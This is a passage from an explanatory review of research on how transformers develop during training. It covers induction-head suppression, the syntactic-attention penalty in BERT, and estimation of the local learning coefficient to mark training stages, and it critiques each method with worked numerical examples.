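The results for the in-context learning score were very different from those for the abstractive tasks. The score improved suddenly in the standard model, as Olsson and colleagues had found, but worsened over training in the HAPAX model. Şahin and colleagues then recalculated the score using only texts in which copying could predict neither the 50th nor the 500th token. The standard model's sudden improvement disappeared, and the two models no longer differed significantly. The jump in the usual score therefore comes mainly from tokens that a model can predict by copying.

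Whether this supports the claim that induction heads account for most of in-context learning depends on how in-context learning is defined. It supports the claim for the original score, since nearly a third of the training tokens are ones that induction could predict and the jump vanishes without them, but weakens it for few-shot tasks that need a new answer, because a model can learn these without the abrupt change. The 2022 paper measured the original score and argued that its conclusions might extend to more complex abilities. The HAPAX results count against that extension for the tasks tested.

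Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction heads are a stepping stone to function-vector heads, which carry information about the task. Function-vector heads still developed in the HAPAX model and still mattered for abstractive tasks, so a model doesn't seem to need the abrupt formation of induction heads first. A weaker version of the suggestion remains possible, because some induction heads did form, and a few weak ones early in training might be enough to help.

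A stricter variant of HAPAX also excluded tokens that merely resembled a repeated pair, such as the same word with and without a leading space. This removed 52.5% of the tokens and reduced copying further. On the usual prompts, the model was worse than the standard one in 17 of the 24 abstractive tasks with a significant difference. With the answer excluded, it was better in 16 of 26. Stronger suppression hurts performance more, but it is hard to tell whether this comes from losing copying or losing other useful training signal. Şahin and colleagues treat the variant as a stress test.

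Their main comparison uses one seed per condition. They also trained two supplementary runs with other seeds, on different hardware and at a different numerical precision, and report similar trends in a pair of models with 2.8 billion weights. Absolute accuracy is only around 20%, so the results concern fairly weak few-shot learners. Larger models could depend on induction more or less than these do.

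### Deriving the timing

An intervention can show that a change moves the abrupt transition, but not why the transition exists or how far it should move. To address this, Reddy (2023), in *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning in an in-context classification task*, started from a small attention-only network and built a reduced model of how an induction head forms. The model reproduces the abrupt transition, which Reddy explains by the fact that the answer depends on several nested operations that the network learns in sequence.

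Reddy attributes the abrupt improvement in in-context learning to the abrupt emergence of an induction head. This agrees with Singh and colleagues, who saw induction heads' attention strengthen as the loss fell.

A derivation also predicts how the delay depends on its causes. In the model that learns three numbers, the wait is roughly one divided by their starting value, so halving that value from 0.01 to 0.005 doubles the wait from about 98 units to 198. In the model that learns two, the same change adds only 0.7 units. The size of the change in delay is therefore a clue to how many parts have to develop together. The formula that Aoyama and colleagues fitted to 35 models uses batch size and text length to predict accurately when induction heads form, but it describes a regularity in observed runs without explaining it.

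A reduced model can reproduce the right curve for the wrong reason, so it needs to be tested with interventions. If three parts slow each other's learning, supplying two of them should remove the plateau, and the clamping experiments confirmed this for copying. But Singh and colleagues identified a different set of parts from Reddy's, so an abrupt curve alone can't show which parts delayed the change.

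## Suppressing syntactic attention in a masked language model

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) tested claim (d), that the formation of a structure changed a model's behaviour, in another setting, the learning of grammar. They found that a grammatical pattern of attention appears abruptly during a steep drop in a model's loss, and that the model gets better at grammar shortly afterwards. They then trained new models with a penalty that discouraged the pattern.

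Chen and colleagues (a different team from the Chen and colleagues of the previous section) worked with BERT, a masked language model, which fills gaps in a text instead of continuing it. Training hides 15% of the tokens, and the model predicts them from the words on both sides, using heads that can attend forwards as well as backwards. The loss counts only these hidden tokens.

### Scoring attention against parsed sentences

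A dependency parse links each word in a sentence, except one, to the word it depends on, called its parent. In "The bird builds ugly nests", the parent of "ugly" is "nests", and the parent of "nests" is "builds". Earlier researchers had noticed that some heads in fully trained BERT models specialise in such links. One head might connect adjectives with their nouns, while another connects verbs with their objects. Chen and colleagues call this specialisation syntactic attention structure.

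To measure it, they take each head's prediction of a word's parent to be whichever other word has the strongest attention link to it, in either direction. For each grammatical relation, they keep the head that predicts best. The unlabelled attachment score (UAS) is the share of words whose parents these heads predict correctly in 1,000 parsed documents from the *Wall Street Journal*. According to the formulas, the researchers choose and score the heads on the same sentences. This makes the score slightly too high at every checkpoint, but it wouldn't create a sudden jump.

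They tested grammatical ability with BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. One sentence in each pair is acceptable ("These patients do respect themselves") and the other is not ("These patients do respect himself"). To score a sentence, they hid each word in turn and added up the log probabilities the model gave to the hidden words. The model was right if the acceptable sentence had the higher total, so guessing would score 50%.

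### What a lag adds to a shared window

In runs with three different seeds, the loss fell steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. The UAS jumped at the start of this drop and then levelled off. The loss kept falling, and BLiMP accuracy began its own sharp rise during the second part of the drop. Chen and colleagues call the two moments the structure onset and the capabilities onset. They date each as the step *t* that maximises

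[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

where *f* is the measured score and Δ is a fixed number of steps. If the UAS were 0.10, 0.12 and 0.40 at three evenly spaced checkpoints, the value for the middle one would be 0.28 − 0.02 = 0.26. The rule returns a step for any curve, however smooth, so the researchers also need to show that the change was sudden.

Several checks suggest that it was. The learning-rate warm-up ended at step 10,000, well before the drop. The jumps remained when Chen and colleagues plotted the scores against how far the weights had moved instead of the number of steps. The jumps also remained with continuous measures in place of accuracy, so they don't depend on counting each answer as right or wrong.

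The claim that the structure comes first is riskier than the claim that both changes occur in the same window, because a single run with the opposite order would count against it. A consistent lag is also evidence against the reverse explanation, that better grammar led the heads to specialise. If the two onsets were unrelated and either order were equally likely, the structure would come first in all three runs with probability 1/8. This is modest evidence, and the calculation assumes that the runs are independent, although they shared a training procedure.

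A common cause can also produce a consistent lag, just as a barometer drops before a storm. Syntactic attention and grammatical ability might both start to develop for the same reason but at different speeds. One good head per relation is enough to raise the UAS, while choosing the right sentence may require several parts of the model to work together.

Chen and colleagues could not confirm the order in five other public BERT runs. Both scores had already risen by step 20,000, and the intermediate checkpoints were too far apart to show which rose first.

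### A penalty on attention between related words

To manipulate the structure itself, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss:

L = L_MLM + λ Σ_i Σ_(j∈D(i)) γ(i, j)

γ(i, j) = max α_ij + max α_ji

L_MLM is the ordinary loss, D(i) is the set of words whose parent is word *i*, and α_ij is the attention weight between words *i* and *j* in one direction. Each maximum is over all heads in all layers. A positive λ penalises attention between related words, and a negative λ rewards it. If the largest attention weight between "ugly" and "nests" is 0.7 in one direction and 0.5 in the other, γ is 1.2, and with λ = 0.001 this pair adds 0.0012 to the loss. The amount is small, but a 512-token text contains hundreds of such pairs.

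The penalty always applies to the strongest link, so shifting syntactic attention to another head doesn't avoid it. Such shifting was a problem for Singh and colleagues in their work on induction heads, because any of eight heads could learn the task alone.

The table gives averages over three seeds, with standard errors. GLUE is a collection of language-understanding tasks. The researchers trained the models further on these tasks before testing them.

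| Model | Loss, step 100,000 | BLiMP | GLUE | Loss, step 300,000 | BLiMP | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 ± 0.01 | 0.74 ± 0.02 | 0.74 ± 0.01 | 1.55 ± 0.00 | 0.75 ± 0.05 | 0.74 ± 0.01 |
| Structure promoted | 2.39 ± 0.03 | 0.74 ± 0.01 | 0.59 ± 0.01 | 2.17 ± 0.04 | 0.77 ± 0.01 | 0.63 ± 0.04 |
| Structure suppressed | 2.02 ± 0.01 | 0.67 ± 0.03 | 0.69 ± 0.02 | 1.76 ± 0.02 | 0.62 ± 0.05 | 0.73 ± 0.00 |
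| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 ± 0.01 | 0.75 ± 0.01 | 0.74 ± 0.00 | 1.55 ± 0.01 | 0.76 ± 0.02 | 0.75 ± 0.01 |

When syntactic attention was suppressed throughout training, neither onset was clearly visible. Instead, the loss curve broke earlier, at about step 6,000, and then declined more gradually. By step 300,000, the suppressed model reached about the same loss as the ordinary model at step 100,000. The steep drop at 20,000 to 30,000 steps therefore seems to depend on syntactic attention, but much of the improvement in loss can happen without it.

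The evidence on grammar is less precise. The suppressed model's BLiMP accuracy was 7 points lower than the ordinary model's at step 100,000 and 13 points lower at step 300,000. Both differences are a little under twice the standard error calculated from the rounded figures. Chen and colleagues count the first difference as significant in a one-sided test. They conclude that the structure is necessary for handling complex grammar, but the suppressed model still did better than guessing. They acknowledge that models eventually find other ways to represent some of these abilities.

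Promoting syntactic attention lowered the loss early in training but did not clearly improve grammatical ability. Later it made the loss and the GLUE results much worse. So if syntactic attention helps a model learn grammar, the model may need only a certain amount of it. This fits the promoted runs, in which grammatical ability began to rise sharply before the UAS had levelled off.

### Why brief suppression helped

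Chen and colleagues attribute the early break in the loss to a competing strategy that relies more on distant words and less on local grammar. With syntactic attention suppressed, the model got better at predicting hidden words from long stretches of text before it got better with shorter ones. If learning syntactic attention early crowds out this strategy, delaying it briefly might help.

They therefore removed the penalty at different steps. Removing it at step 3,000 made the jump in UAS earlier and larger, and lowered the loss at step 100,000 from 1.77 to 1.75. The advantage had disappeared by step 300,000. The researchers had picked 3,000 steps because it gave the lowest loss at step 100,000 among the durations they tried, so some of the small gain may be luck. A comparison on new seeds would show how much.

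It is also unclear what this experiment suppressed. The penalty ended long before the structure forms in an ordinary run, at around step 20,000, so it can only have affected the weaker attention between related words that comes earlier. The result therefore doesn't show that a model benefits from losing the structure once it has formed.

Longer suppression was harmful. Models did worst when the penalty ended around step 6,000, during the early break in the loss. When suppression lasted even longer, the UAS did not jump. Models whose penalty ended later had less time to recover by step 100,000, so Chen and colleagues also compared all models 50,000 steps after the penalty ended and found the same overall pattern.

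### Whether the penalty damaged more than syntax

The penalty discourages attention between certain pairs of words, whatever the model uses that attention for. Many related words are neighbours, such as "ugly" and "nests", so the penalty may also make the model worse at using nearby words in general. Chen and colleagues found that suppressed models attended less to nearby words than ordinary models did. This could raise the loss and lower BLiMP accuracy even if the grammatical specialisation of the heads didn't matter.

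They reply that the intervention targets syntax closely, so whatever it affects is either the structure or something strongly associated with it. They also report that when they changed when the structure formed, grammatical ability still rose after it. This is better evidence than a lag in ordinary runs, because grammatical ability would not have shifted with the structure if it developed on a fixed schedule. But removing the penalty frees all attention between related words at once, so the removal could be the common cause of both changes.

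The table gives two more reasons to doubt that general damage explains everything. The promoted model had a higher loss than the suppressed one but better BLiMP accuracy, so a high loss does not by itself imply poor grammar. By step 300,000, the suppressed model was only 1 point behind the ordinary one on GLUE but 13 points behind on BLiMP.

Neither comparison separates the effect of grammar from the effect of using nearby words. The paper lacks the control needed to do this, which is a model with an equally strong penalty on attention between grammatically unrelated words, matched for distance. If that model's BLiMP accuracy fell just as much, the grammatical relation between the words would not explain the drop.

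### Later tests in other models

The closest later test, *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (Aoyama and Wilcox, 2025), used models that predict the next token, including Pythia and small versions of GPT-2. In Pythia, the UAS jumped at around 512 million tokens and BLiMP accuracy rose sharply straight afterwards, the same order as in BERT. In the small GPT-2 models, accuracy had been rising since about 4 million tokens. It stopped rising between 32 and 64 million, around when the structure appeared, and then rose again. The structure therefore can't have caused the first improvement, although it came before the second.

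Aoyama and Wilcox also trained two-layer GPT-2 models with a similar penalty. With λ = 0.001, the UAS rose briefly and then fell to almost zero. With λ = 0.01, it hardly rose at all. After the point where the structure normally forms, the ordinary model had the highest BLiMP accuracy and the model with the stronger penalty had the lowest. This supports the original finding in another kind of model, though a stronger penalty would also do more harm unrelated to syntactic attention. Aoyama and Wilcox don't report repeating the runs with different seeds.

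In another set of runs, they penalised the attention pattern of induction heads, which lowered in-context learning. They report only how each penalty affected the ability it targeted. They could also have tested these models on BLiMP and measured in-context learning in the models with the syntax penalty. If each penalty harmed only the ability it targeted, general damage to the models would be a less likely explanation.

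The main question was how well a model's predictions match the time people spend reading each word. This match normally gets worse after the structure forms, but the syntax penalty tended to improve it late in training. A better match doesn't show that the penalised models were working well, because ordinary models match human reading best before they are fully trained.

The training set-up may influence both changes. Aoyama and colleagues point out that batch size affects when syntactic attention emerges, as it does for induction heads. In *Attention Head Specialization*, Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) trained small BERT models on fixed sets of 1,000 to 60,000 sequences, with five seeds for each size. Syntactic attention and the accompanying drop in the loss appeared only when the set was large enough. With too few sequences, the models overfitted early. This is further evidence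 that the two changes belong together, but sufficient data could enable each of them separately. Catteau and colleagues did not suppress syntactic attention or test grammar with BLiMP.

Among 25 finished BERT models that differed only in their seeds, however, Chen and colleagues found no significant correlation between UAS and BLiMP accuracy. Aoyama and Wilcox take this to mean that the strength of syntactic attention doesn't explain a model's eventual grammatical ability. But all 25 models were trained normally, so we can learn little from them about a model in which syntactic attention never forms.

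Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, found a similar gap across 32 models with up to 8 billion weights. They trained small programs called probes to recover parses from the models' internal vectors rather than from attention. The probes' accuracy did not predict the models' overall accuracy on BLiMP. A high parsing score is therefore a poor substitute for testing grammar directly, but this doesn't contradict the suppression experiments, which concern how the ability develops.

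*Evaluating distillation methods for data-efficient syntax learning* (2025) compared small GPT-2 models that learned by imitating a larger model's output probabilities with ones that imitated its attention. Imitating the probabilities greatly reduced the data the small models needed, while imitating attention brought minimal benefit, even on grammatical tests. Promoting syntactic attention in the masked language model also did not clearly improve BLiMP accuracy. Together, these results suggest that giving a model the right attention patterns is not enough to teach it grammar, but they leave open whether a model that learns on its own needs those patterns.

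## Drawing stage boundaries from the local learning coefficient

The studies described so far started with a structure or a behaviour and looked for the moment when it appeared. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) identified the stages first. They tracked one number, the local learning coefficient (LLC), through training and divided training into stages wherever its curve went flat. They looked for changes in the model that matched the stages only after that.

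This order avoids a weakness in the timing evidence for induction heads, where Olsson and colleagues drew the window from one of the curves they were comparing. The LLC uses no attention patterns and no measure of in-context learning, so it won't necessarily match either. But it does depend on the loss, because researchers estimate it from the losses of slightly altered copies of the model.

Hoogland and colleagues studied two models. One is a language model with two attention layers, no MLP blocks and about 3 million weights. The other is a transformer with about 50,000 weights that learns linear regression from its context. Given pairs of inputs and outputs produced by a hidden linear rule plus noise, it has to predict the output for the next input.

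### How fast the volume of good weights shrinks

The weights of a model are the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension per weight, and the loss gives each point a height. This is the loss landscape. Let w\* be a point at the bottom of a valley, and let V(ε) be the volume of all nearby points whose loss is at most ε above the minimum. As ε falls towards zero, this volume shrinks, and the LLC, written λ, is the rate at which it does so:

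V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ

The constant c doesn't depend on ε. In some cases the formula also contains a power of log(1/ε), which changes much more slowly.

With a single weight w and the loss w², the values of w whose loss is within ε of the minimum lie between −√ε and √ε. Their "volume" is the length 2ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. With the loss w⁴, the length is 2ε^(1/4) and λ is 1/4. Making ε 10,000 times smaller shortens the first interval by a factor of 100 and the second by a factor of 10. If the weight has no effect on the loss, the interval doesn't shrink and λ is 0.

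When the loss is a sum of separate terms, one for each weight, their contributions to the learning coefficient add up. For three quadratic terms, the points with loss below ε fill a ball of radius √ε, whose volume is proportional to ε^(3/2).

| Loss near the minimum | Share of each weight | λ |
|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² + w₃² | 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 | 3/2 |
| w₁² + w₂², with w₃ unused | 1/2 + 1/2 + 0 | 1 |
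| w₁² + w₂⁴ + w₃⁴ | 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 | 1 |

Changing a weight's term from quadratic to quartic lowers its contribution to the LLC from 1/2 to 1/4. The last two rows have the same LLC although only one has an unused weight, so quite different landscapes can share the same λ. The LLC is not always a sum of separate contributions from each weight. For example, the loss w₁²w₂⁴ is zero whenever either weight is zero, and its LLC at the origin is 1/4.

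A minimum is degenerate if a small change to the weights in some direction leaves the loss unchanged or raises it less than a quadratic term would. For a model with *d* weights, the LLC is *d*/2 if the loss rises quadratically in every direction and lower if the minimum is degenerate.

The LLC depends on how fast the low-loss region shrinks as the loss threshold ε falls, not on how steep the loss is. The loss 100w² is steeper than w², and its low-loss interval is ten times narrower at every ε, but both intervals shrink in proportion to √ε, so λ is 1/2 for both. Hoogland and colleagues therefore advise against thinking of the LLC as the breadth of a valley.

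### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

Nobody can measure these volumes directly in a space with millions of dimensions. Hoogland and colleagues used an estimator developed by Edmund Lau and colleagues:

λ̂ = nβ(E[ℓ_n(w)] − ℓ_n(w\*))

Here ℓ_n is the average loss on *n* samples of data, and β is a setting called the inverse temperature. E is an average over weights *w* drawn at random near w\*, with probability proportional to

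exp(−nβ ℓ_n(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w\*‖²)

The first term favours weights with a low loss. The second keeps *w* close to w\*, and γ sets how strongly. If the landscape is very degenerate, random draws often land on weights with a loss almost as low as that of w\*, so the average loss rises little and the estimate is low.

The simple cases show why the estimate includes the factor nβ. Without the tether, the loss w² gives a normal distribution with variance 1/(2nβ). The average loss is then also 1/(2nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives 1/2. For w⁴, the average loss is 1/(4nβ), so the estimate is 1/4. Both estimates match the exact values for any nβ.

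For a real model, the draws come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles ordinary training with added noise. A chain starts at w\* and changes the weights at each step by

Δw = −(s/2)[nβ∇ℓ_m(w) + γ(w − w\*)] + noise

where *s* is the step size, ∇ℓ_m is the gradient of the loss on a random batch of *m* samples, and the noise has variance *s*. The gradient pulls the weights towards a lower loss, the tether pulls them back to w\*, and the noise keeps them moving. The average loss along several such chains replaces E[ℓ_n(w)]. To save computation, Hoogland and colleagues used the batch losses that they had already calculated for the gradients.

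Each estimate of the local learning coefficient used 20 chains of 200 steps for the language model. For the regression model, each estimate used 10 chains of 5,000 steps, with the first 1,000 steps of each chain discarded as burn-in to let the chains settle. Estimating the coefficient's whole curve over training took about 200 hours on one GPU, even for the small language model.

A later study, *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025), used a similar regression task. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues trained small networks to add numbers modulo a prime.

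| Model | Chains | Steps per chain | Of which burn-in | nβ | Step size | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model (2024) | 20 | 200 | none given | 21.7 | 0.001 | 100 or 200 |
| Regression model (2024) | 10 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 66.7 | 0.0003 | 67 or 133 |
| Regression models (2025) | 8 | 4,000 | 2,500 | 30 | 0.00005 | 0.01 |
| Modular addition (2026) | 3 | 700 | 100 | 30 | 0.0001 | 5 |

Hoogland and colleagues state the rule nβ = m/ln m. It gives 21.7 for the language model's batches of 100, but would give 148 for the regression model's batches of 1,024, so they can't have applied it to both. With millions of samples, the usual choice in the theory, β = 1/ln n, makes nβ so large that the gradient overwhelms the noise unless the steps are tiny.

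The two values of γ come from inconsistencies within and between versions of the paper. For the language model, an earlier version gives 100 in its text and 200 in a table. That version defines the tether's pull per step as sγ/2, and the journal version defines it as sγ/4. The two values may describe the same experiment, since a γ of 100 under the first definition and 200 under the second both draw a weight back by 5% of its distance from w\* at each step. It would be safer to check the code before repeating the work.

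With a pull of 5% per step, a chain's position largely stops depending on its earlier position within about 20 steps, so 200 steps are more adequate than they may seem. But a weight that doesn't affect the loss would move only about 0.1 from its starting value, so the chains sample a small neighbourhood. In the 2025 regression study, a γ of 0.01 has almost no effect over 4,000 steps, and the length of the chain limits how far it moves.

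The tether also makes the estimate depend on curvature, although the LLC itself does not. For the loss aw², the estimated share of the weight is

½ · 2nβa / (2nβa + γ)

With nβ = 21.7 and γ = 100, the estimated share is 0.49 if *a* is 100, 0.15 if *a* is 1, and 0.002 if *a* is 0.01. The true share is 1/2 in all three cases. The estimate can therefore rise when a direction becomes steeper during training, even if degeneracy doesn't change. This simple case doesn't show how large the effect is in a transformer, but it gives a reason to distrust comparisons between estimates made with different settings. Cullen and colleagues kept their settings fixed across all runs for a similar reason, and treated absolute values as meaningful only up to a scale that depends on the estimator.

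### Why a flat stretch might separate two stages

The idea of using flat stretches as boundaries comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that covers degenerate models. A Bayesian analysis doesn't train one model. It gives every possible setting of the weights a probability that depends on how well it explains *n* samples. Regions of the landscape compete, and the region with the lowest free energy receives most of the probability:

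F ≈ n·ℓ_n(w\*) + λ ln n

Suppose region A has a loss of 0.50 and an LLC of 10, while region B has a loss of 0.49 and an LLC of 30. With 1,000 samples, the free energies are about 569 for A and 697 for B, so A, the more degenerate region, is more probable despite its higher loss. With 100,000 samples they are about 50,115 and 49,345, so B is more probable. The free energies are equal at about 19,800 samples, and the probability moves rapidly from A to B around that point. On this picture, a steady LLC means the model is staying in one region, and a changing LLC means it is moving to another.

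Training a transformer differs from Bayesian inference because it follows one setting of the weights, and a training step isn't an additional sample. Hoogland and colleagues present the connection between the two as an analogy. They support it with a 2023 experiment by Zhongtian Chen and colleagues, in which small autoencoders switched rapidly between ways of encoding their data, both in Bayesian inference and in ordinary training, and the estimated LLC changed suddenly with each switch. Cullen and colleagues use the LLC to compare which regions of weight space are preferred under the theory, and explicitly treat the timing of moves between regions as a separate question about training dynamics.

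The theory also explains rises in the LLC more easily than falls. In the standard example, more data favors solutions that fit better despite a higher LLC. But the estimated LLC falls during the language model's third stage, and it falls sharply during the regression model's third and fourth stages. A fall in the LLC at constant loss would also lower the free energy, but Hoogland and colleagues call a full account of these stages an open problem. So the theory motivates the rule for drawing boundaries but doesn't prove that it works.

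### From a curve to a list of boundaries

Hoogland and colleagues estimate the local learning coefficient (LLC) at every checkpoint. Because these estimates are noisy, they fit a smooth curve through them with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that assumes nearby points have similar values. They then calculate the curve's slope against the logarithm of training time and mark a boundary wherever the slope is zero. They use the logarithm because the LLC, like the loss, changes more slowly as training goes on.

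Boundaries are easy to find at peaks and troughs, where the slope passes through zero. They are harder to find at a pause in a longer rise or fall, because the slope may become small without reaching zero. The procedure therefore needs a tolerance below which a slope counts as flat. It also requires the size of the slope to be at a local minimum, since otherwise several neighbouring checkpoints could all count as boundaries.

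This gave five stages for each model. The boundaries are at about steps 900, 6,500, 8,500 and 17,000 in the language model, and at about steps 1,000, 40,000, 126,000 and 320,000 in the regression model. They aren't all equally well supported. The regression model's LLC falls in the stages on both sides of step 126,000, so that boundary must be a pause in the fall, and whether it is detected depends on the tolerance.

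The table uses an invented curve to illustrate this sensitivity. The slope at each checkpoint is the difference between the estimates at the checkpoints before and after it, divided by the time between them. One column measures time in doublings, which is a logarithmic scale, and the other in thousands of steps.

| Step | Estimated LLC | Slope per doubling | Slope per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
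| 250 | 20 | | |
| 500 | 36 | 13.5 | 36.0 |
| 1,000 | 47 | 7.0 | 9.3 |
| 2,000 | 50 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 4,000 | 53 | 5.5 | 1.8 |
| 8,000 | 61 | 10.5 | 1.75 |
| 16,000 | 74 | 0 | 0 |
| 32,000 | 61 | −14.5 | −0.6 |
| 64,000 | 45 | | |

With a tolerance of 2 per doubling, the only boundary is the peak at step 16,000, so training has two stages. Raising the tolerance to 4, with the same model and estimates, makes the pause at step 2,000 a boundary too, so training has three stages.

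In linear time, the pause at step 2,000 is not detected at any tolerance, because the slope per 1,000 steps keeps falling from step 500 to step 16,000 and so has no local minimum there. The peak is still detected, because a slope of zero is zero on either scale. Switching between linear and logarithmic time therefore mainly affects the pauses, unless it also changes the smoothing.

Saving fewer checkpoints can also hide the pause. If the researcher had saved only steps 250, 1,000, 4,000, 16,000 and 64,000, the slopes at the three middle checkpoints would be about 8.3, 6.8 and −2 per doubling, and no pause would be visible. Smoothing can hide it too, because averaging each estimate with its two neighbours raises the slope at step 2,000 from 3 to about 5, above the tolerance of 4.

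Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries are sensitive to the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, the time scale and the tolerance. They add that once these are fixed, the procedure finds the stages without further human judgement. A researcher therefore cannot move individual boundaries to fit the behaviour, but can still choose a tolerance that gives a convenient number of stages. A plot of the number of boundaries against the tolerance would show whether the published division holds over a wide range of tolerances.

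### Noise that the curve hides

Hoogland and colleagues reset the random seed before estimating the LLC at each checkpoint, so the chains at every checkpoint receive the same sequence of noise and the same batches of data. This makes the LLC curve smoother. When they used different seeds, the curve had the same overall shape, and the difference was barely noticeable except towards the end of training.

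The method is reasonable for measuring a slope. Suppose each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 5. If the errors at two neighbouring checkpoints are independent, the error in the difference between the estimates has a standard deviation of about 7. If shared noise gives the errors a correlation of 0.9, that standard deviation falls to about 2.2.

But the smoothness of the resulting curve is then little evidence of its accuracy. The estimates could all be too high or all too low, and a bend could come from how one particular noise sequence interacts with the changing landscape. Repeating the whole curve with several noise sequences would show whether the boundaries move. For the regression model, Hoogland and colleagues report a standard deviation of only 4.2 between estimates with different seeds, averaged over training. The average doesn't show whether the error was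 larger near the boundaries, where a small error matters most. In the invented curve, independent errors with a standard deviation of 2 would give the slope at step 2,000 an error of 1.4. A slope of 3 could then easily fall below a tolerance of 2 or rise above a tolerance of 4.

Late in the language model's training, the noise is too high for the procedure to be useful. The fifth stage could be divided further, but Hoogland and colleagues draw no conclusions from this.

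### Using the estimator where the theory does not apply

The theory defines the LLC only at a local minimum of the loss. A model in the middle of training is usually not at one, since its loss is still falling. From such a point, the chains can move downhill.

Suppose the loss near w\* is linear, with a gradient of length *g*. The gradient pulls the chain downhill until the tether stops it, so the chain's average loss is lower than the loss at w\*, and the estimate is about −(nβ)²g²/γ. With nβ = 21.7 and γ = 100, this is −4.7g². If the gradient shrinks during training, the estimate can rise even though the landscape has not become less degenerate. A stronger tether reduces this error but increases the estimate's dependence on curvature described above.

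Hoogland and colleagues discuss the problem and suggest that the estimator may be measuring the LLC of a different landscape, where the current weights are at a critical point, but they leave the question to future work. They report stable estimates throughout training when the tether is strong enough, which is reassuring but doesn't show that the estimates are right.

The theory also assumes that the loss is the negative log likelihood of a statistical model. The paper's loss isn't quite one, because it sums over predictions from overlapping stretches of the same text. This seems to matter less, since estimates using a proper likelihood at several checkpoints came out in the same order and were nearly identical, except at the final checkpoint.

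The sampler can also fail. Its chains can diverge, stop before they have settled, or escape to a better minimum nearby. An escape can make the estimate negative, which a true LLC never is. Hoogland and colleagues looked for these problems by plotting the running estimate along each chain. They chose their sampler settings at the final checkpoints and then tested them on some earlier checkpoints, because settings that work at the end of training can make the chains diverge at earlier checkpoints. In the regression model, they found that batch size made little difference within the range they tried, and that dataset size stopped mattering above a certain point.

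### Tests against known values

A plausible curve may still be wrong, so the estimator needs to be tested on networks whose LLC is known, such as deep linear networks. These networks multiply their input by several matrices in a row, with no other operation in between. They can be very degenerate, because many sets of matrices have the same product, but mathematicians have worked out their LLCs exactly.

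*From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) used such networks to compare SGLD with four other samplers, on models with up to about 100 million weights. Earlier tests by Lau and colleagues had compared estimates with a lower bound on the true value, but Hitchcock and Hoogland constructed weights for which they could calculate the true value.

Plain SGLD, the sampler in the 2024 study, could give accurate averages only within a narrow range of step sizes, where many of its chains diverged. Its estimates were accurate at typical minima but consistently too low at the most degenerate ones. A variant called RMSProp-SGLD adjusts the step for each weight according to the size of its recent gradients. It worked over a wider range of step sizes, and its estimates varied less but were too high at typical minima. It was also better at ordering estimates correctly, which matters more than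 their absolute values for a curve over training.

*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* reports the same conclusion about the two samplers from a preliminary test. The researchers chose settings that gave the correct LLC for a deep linear network.

If SGLD's estimate is always too low but still rises and falls with the true LLC, the boundaries at peaks and troughs stay in the right place. A pause could still appear or disappear, because this bias changes the slopes that the researcher compares with the tolerance. If the bias also depends on something else that changes during training, such as curvature, it can move the peaks as well.

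Hitchcock and Hoogland also tried both samplers on a four-layer attention-only transformer, estimating a version of the LLC for single attention heads over training. Only RMSProp-SGLD gave consistent curves. When the step size was too large, RMSProp-SGLD failed visibly by returning no valid number, whereas plain SGLD could return a plausible but inaccurate one. This doesn't show that the 2024 curves are wrong, since Hoogland and colleagues had tuned their settings and inspected their chains, but their diagnostics might have missed some errors. Re-estimating the same checkpoints with RMSProp-SGLD would be a useful test.

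The benchmark never tests quartic degeneracy. In deep linear networks, the LLC is always half the number of independent constraints that a low loss places on the weights, so each constraint contributes 1/2, whereas a quartic direction contributes 1/4. The good results also have no mathematical guarantee. Hitchcock and Hoogland proved that the usual conditions for SGLD to converge fail in deep linear networks with more than one layer, and they call SGLD's success an open theoretical problem.

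Cullen and colleagues tested the estimator on networks that are not linear. Their networks have one hidden layer of *K* units that square their inputs, and learn to add numbers modulo a prime *p*. They derived a formula for the LLC of the trained network:

λ = ½K(3p − 1)

The estimates increased linearly with both *K* and *p*, as the formula predicts. However, the network has 3*pK* weights, and for *p* = 53 the formula gives a value only 0.6% below half that number. Any measure proportional to the number of weights would have passed this test, so the test provides little evidence that the estimator detects degeneracy in these networks.

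### Whether curvature would have found the same boundaries

The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, is a simpler way to describe the landscape. Its eigenvalues measure the curvature in different directions, and its trace is their sum. Hoogland and colleagues calculated the trace and the largest eigenvalues for the regression model, on a batch of 1,024 samples, to see whether these would show the same stages. The Hessian measures showed only one of the four stage boundaries.

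One reason could be that the steepest directions dominate these statistics, while degeneracy concerns the flattest directions. For example, the losses w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ and w₁²w₂⁴ both have a Hessian of zero at the origin, but their LLCs there are 1/2 and 1/4.

The curvature and the LLC rose together at first. At about step 20,000 the curvature began to fall, while the LLC kept rising until about step 40,000. Both then fell until about step 120,000, when the curvature started to rise again. This last turn is close to the boundary at step 126,000 and is probably the one identified from the Hessian. If so, it gives some independent support to a boundary that otherwise depends on the tolerance.

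The comparison shows that the LLC estimate measures something different from the largest curvatures, but not that the LLC's boundaries are the right ones, because those boundaries are the standard used in the comparison. If turns in the curvature were the standard instead, the LLC would have missed the one at step 20,000, in the middle of its second stage. Deciding which turn matters requires knowing what else changed in the model at each point. The boundaries at steps 1,000 and 40,000 are also clearly visible in the regression model's loss curve, so a researcher could have found them without either measure. Hoogland and colleagues report the comparison only for the regression model, not for the language model in which induction heads form.

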